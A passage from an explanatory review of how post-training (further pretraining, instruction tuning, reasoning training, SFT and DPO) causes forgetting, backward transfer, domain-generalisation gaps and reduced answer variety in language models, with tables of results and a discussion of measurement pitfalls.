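This is 73.3% in the example, and much lower for a weak model, which has little to forget.

The independence assumption is doubtful because a model often still can't answer the questions it couldn't answer before training. Suppose that the model in the example knew 733 answers, forgot 133 of them and learned none. Random guessing would produce, on average, exactly the counts in the table. The corrected forgetting of 13% is close to the truth here only because two errors nearly cancel. The formula underestimates how many lucky guesses turn into wrong answers, and it leaves out forgotten answers that the model later guesses correctly. The corrected backward transfer of 3% comes entirely from lucky guesses, so small gains on this measure are weak evidence of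 learning.

Real models may not guess at random either. To check the measure, Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times and calculated forgetting from the questions on which pairs of runs agreed. The results correlated strongly with the corrected measure. INTELLECT-2 also gives a rough idea of the noise, because further reinforcement learning seems to have left the model largely unchanged. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer was 1.4%.

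### Results by training stage

The table gives the range of corrected totals for each kind of training, as percentages of all questions. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

| Further training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code or mathematics | 6.4 to 12.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
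| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4 to 21.4 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3 to 28.8 | 1.4 to 9.7 |

The study offers a way to measure the effect of preference training but doesn't estimate it, because none of these comparisons isolates preference training. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used DPO as one step in making their instruction-tuned models, but the figures cover all the training after pretraining. The other rows concern further pretraining and reasoning.

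The extreme value of 21.4% is for Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which often did not follow the instructions in the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Without it, the highest forgetting in that row is 9.3%. The other extreme value, 28.8%, is for OpenMath2 and may be in the wrong row. Its ceilings are identical to those of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B in every subject, so it was probably compared with that model rather than an instruction-tuned one.

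Among the models trained on large reasoning datasets, those trained only on code or mathematics generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture. There was no systematic difference in forgetting between models trained with SFT and those trained with reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle whether fresh samples prevent forgetting, because the public models also differ in their data and starting points.

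The size of the parameter change was a poor guide to forgetting. Harmon and colleagues divided the length of the change by the length of the original parameter vector. This ratio was 1.8% for OpenThinker, which had 12.6% forgetting, about 20% for OpenThinker3, which had 8.4%, and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which had 7.6%. The ratio did fit the merging results, since OpenThinker had the smallest ratio of the three and was the only one that tolerated merging. In Shenfeld and colleagues' earlier digit experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting better than parameter distance did.

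### Subjects and model sizes

Forgetting after instruction tuning was highest in the culture and knowledge categories. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of answers in culture and 20.6% in knowledge, but only 5.9% in science and technology.

These labels are broader than the tests they cover. The culture category consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. The knowledge category includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so a drop in either category may have little to do with forgotten facts.

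Larger models generally forgot less after instruction tuning. The last column but one divides forgetting by its ceiling, which makes the trend clearer.

| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | Forgetting (%) | Ceiling (%) | Forgetting / ceiling | Backward transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.5 | 50.2 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| 7B | 8.2 | 58.6 | 0.14 | 11.0 |
| 14B | 8.0 | 69.7 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| 32B | 6.7 | 72.3 | 0.09 | 8.2 |

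Harmon and colleagues write in one place that backward transfer increases with size after instruction tuning, but these figures mostly fall. One would expect a fall, since larger models start with fewer wrong answers to correct. Forgetting showed no steady trend after further pretraining on code, going from 6.8% to 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as the models grew.

### Lost knowledge or knowledge that is harder to elicit

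A model may still know an answer that it no longer gives, and Harmon and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish this from forgetting. In one test, they gave pretrained coding models a chat-style question without examples, and the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might continue its reply with code and bury the answer in it. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question.

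Fine-tuning can also change which task a model infers from a prompt. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024), which Harmon and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning skews this inference but does not erase the model's abilities. This may be why the models trained on Countdown puzzles could no longer chat, in which case a clearer prompt might restore their ordinary replies.

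To test whether post-training removed an answer, a researcher can give the original and post-trained models the same questions with examples, varying the wording and answer format. If one of these prompts reliably brings back the answer, the post-trained model had not lost it. If none does, the answer may be gone, or the researcher may not have found the right prompt. The examples must show only the format, because examples that teach the skill would hide a real loss.

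Using the same prompts for both models also matters when measuring gains. Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models a few examples and asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics category, the pretrained models answered without writing out any reasoning. Instruction tuning appeared to add between 15.9% and 19.0% to the mathematics answers of the general Qwen2.5 models, but some of that gain may come from letting the model write out its reasoning. When they compared pretrained models with their coding versions, both had the same kind of prompt, and the mathematics gains were only 2.4% to 3.4%.

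*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a way to update a model's factual knowledge, and treats storing facts and eliciting them as separate problems. After further pretraining on new material, the model left out its reasoning when answering questions. Ordinary DPO shortened the reasoning further, while the proposed variant made the model give its reasons before answering. Such changes in how a model answers can affect its test score even if the stored facts stay the same.

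Recovery after more training is another sign that a model has kept an ability. In *CapTrack*, Llama models were 13.5% worse at following instructions after SFT on legal data, but only 1.7% worse after a further stage of DPO. The models had probably kept much of the ability, though the DPO stage used 126,000 preference pairs and may have retaught some of it.

### Other distortions

Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. If a researcher leaves out the markers or uses another model's, the model's score can fall even though its abilities haven't changed. Harmon and colleagues used each model's own template where one existed.

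Scoring programs also have to find the answer in the text. The prompt required models to end with a line containing only the word "Answer" and a letter. Some reasoning models gave a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers, and coding models stored the right answer in a variable and printed it. A program that searches only for a letter marks all of these wrong.

Harmon and colleagues later used a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to grade the answers. This made Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct less of an outlier and left the other trends unchanged. However, the second model is given the correct answer, which could lead it to mark some wrong answers as correct.

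A long answer can be marked wrong because it is cut off at the output limit. Harmon and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and found this sufficient, but two Qwen2.5-Math models had a limit of only 4,096. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, 2.8% of the answers from the best checkpoint repeated themselves until they reached the limit, and 14% did so at the end of training. This repetition is a real failure for users, but it is not a loss of knowledge.

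Sampling adds noise because the same model can answer a question differently each time. Most of the totals in Harmon and colleagues' study had a standard deviation below one point, but it reached 4.6 points for OpenThinker's forgetting in culture. A small software mistake can also look like forgetting, as the inconsistent tokenizer settings did in Apertus 1.5.

### What happens under DPO

*CapTrack* has more direct evidence on preference training. The study used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO to train seven instruction-tuned models on legal and medical data. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters. After training, they were tested on adapted versions of 28 benchmarks. Changes are reported as percentages of the starting model's score, so a 10% loss from a score of 60 is six points.

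DPO did much less damage than SFT. In a controlled run meant to rule out differences in the data, DPO lowered the average by 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT. But the researchers used one fixed training configuration across all models, and the learning-rate experiments by Piskorz and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues suggest that well-tuned SFT might lose less.

Some of the largest losses did not show up on standard benchmarks. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on MMLU-Pro (by 0.4%) and IFEval (by 0.7%), but became 16.4% worse on tests in several languages. DPO also caused losses that an English multiple-choice test would not detect. Multilingual performance fell by around 9%, although factual knowledge stayed largely intact, and Llama models became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

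Some of the other changes are not clearly losses. SFT made Gemma's answers 39.3% less wordy, which some users would welcome. It also reduced Gemma's tendency to attempt requests with missing information by 54.9%, though the right behaviour depends on the request. The researchers count both changes as drift and say their importance depends on the application. They found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size, whereas Harmon and colleagues found one for instruction tuning. But they gave every size the same training, while Harmon and colleagues compared finished models whose developers could adjust the training to each size.

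In *Style-Debiased DPO*, further pretraining caused nearly nine tenths of the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks, and the DPO stage caused the rest. Half of the training data was general preference pairs, which probably helped, but there was no run without them. The average also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Nobody seems to have applied Harmon and colleagues' count to a model immediately before and after DPO. Doing so would take little more than saving the individual answers from tests that developers already run.

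### Performance in a new domain

Preference training can also improve a model on the kind of prompt it was trained on and do little on other kinds. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on Reddit posts.

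| Training | Reddit posts (%) | News articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.2 | 38.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO added 25.6 points on Reddit posts, the training domain, and 2.2 on news, which doubled the gap between the two from 23.5 points to 46.9. Karouzos and colleagues interpret large gaps like this as poor generalisation. The result is disappointing, but it does not show forgetting, because the news summaries did not get worse.

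The online methods, PPO and GRPO, did far better on news, though PPO lost ground on Reddit posts. This advantage almost disappeared with OLMo-3-7B, whose win rate on news was 40.1% after DPO, 41.7% after PPO and 42.8% after GRPO. When the experiment was repeated with questions about engineering and cooking, the change of domain made little difference for most methods. The Llama result therefore shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of the methods.

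The earlier SFT data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When Karouzos and colleagues included news articles in the SFT stage and left the DPO data unchanged, Llama's win rate on news rose from 38.3% to 68.5%, and its win rate on Reddit posts also rose slightly.

### Less varied answers

Artificial preference pairs in the new domain produced a larger gain. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote news summaries. These served as the chosen responses, and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. SFT on the Llama summaries followed by DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5%. SFT alone reached 83.4%, so imitating the larger model was enough and DPO did not help.

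Training also made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average similarity between them. DPO on Reddit posts lowered this measure to 0.23, and the methods that learned from fixed artificial data lowered it to 0.06 or 0.07. Nearly identical outputs are useless for brainstorming, though they are no problem for someone who needs one accurate summary. A benchmark that scores one answer per question can't detect this loss of variety.

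Averaging can hide a loss of variety just as it hides forgotten answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the old LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO and two related methods, and combined three measures of diversity into one score. The combined score was similar for all the methods, but on the measure based on similarity of meaning, preference training generally made answers less varied than SFT did.

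Janiak and colleagues also found that DPO was among the best methods for factual accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, which seems to conflict with the Reddit experiment. Their training data covered many kinds of instructions, while the Llama model in the Reddit experiment was trained on one task with text from one source.
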